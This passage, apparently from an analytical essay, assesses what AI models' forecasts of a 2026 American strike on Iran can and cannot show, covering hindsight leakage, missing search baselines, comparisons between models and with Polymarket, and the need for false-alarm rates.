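Global Trade Alert (2026) is more open about the same risk. It publishes 14 AI agents' forecasts of when the American strikes will end, and labels the forecasts dated before 13 March as backfilled and possibly affected by hindsight.

### How much one war can settle

None of these model forecasts was a warning in the full sense. The study took place after the war had started, the bot comments on Manifold were reassuring, and the newspaper that published the chatbots' dates said they were not predictions. The closest thing to a full warning was a human-written paper that ACAPS published on 10 February, 18 days before the attack. It was explicit and addressed organisations that could move staff and supplies. People at Sentinel had raised the possibility of an attack even earlier. The models discussed Iran because someone asked them to, so the case provides no evidence that a model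 would have picked out Iran unprompted.

The study also doesn't test whether search helps, because the researchers used only a prepared file of 158 articles. A model given no news might have assigned a strike a much lower probability, and the difference would have shown how much the articles contributed.

The case does provide modest evidence that models can recognise a crisis when they read about one. Suppose a forecaster who had noticed nothing unusual would have put the chance of a strike at 5%. The five models' average was 81%, about 16 times as high. If the files didn't leak the outcome, that is good evidence against the concern that models always predict the status quo.

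The case cannot show which model is best. Claude gave the attack a probability of 90%, which is 1.2 times GPT-5.4's 75%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 that Claude was the better forecaster would take more than sixteen separate crises, all ending in an attack and all with the same gap between the two models. The case also cannot show whether the models forecast better than the crowd, because Polymarket's 61% had a deadline of 31 March and the models' forecasts had none.

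Above all, a single attack cannot reveal a false-alarm rate. A model that gives a 90% chance of war in every crisis would have matched the best forecast in the table. Detecting that flaw requires similar crises that did not end in an attack. In June 2019, Trump approved strikes on Iran and called them off shortly before they were due to begin, but that case cannot test current models because their training data includes the outcome. The comparison has to come from future military build-ups, and forecasts for the ones that end without an attack will be available only if someone records them before the outcome is known.
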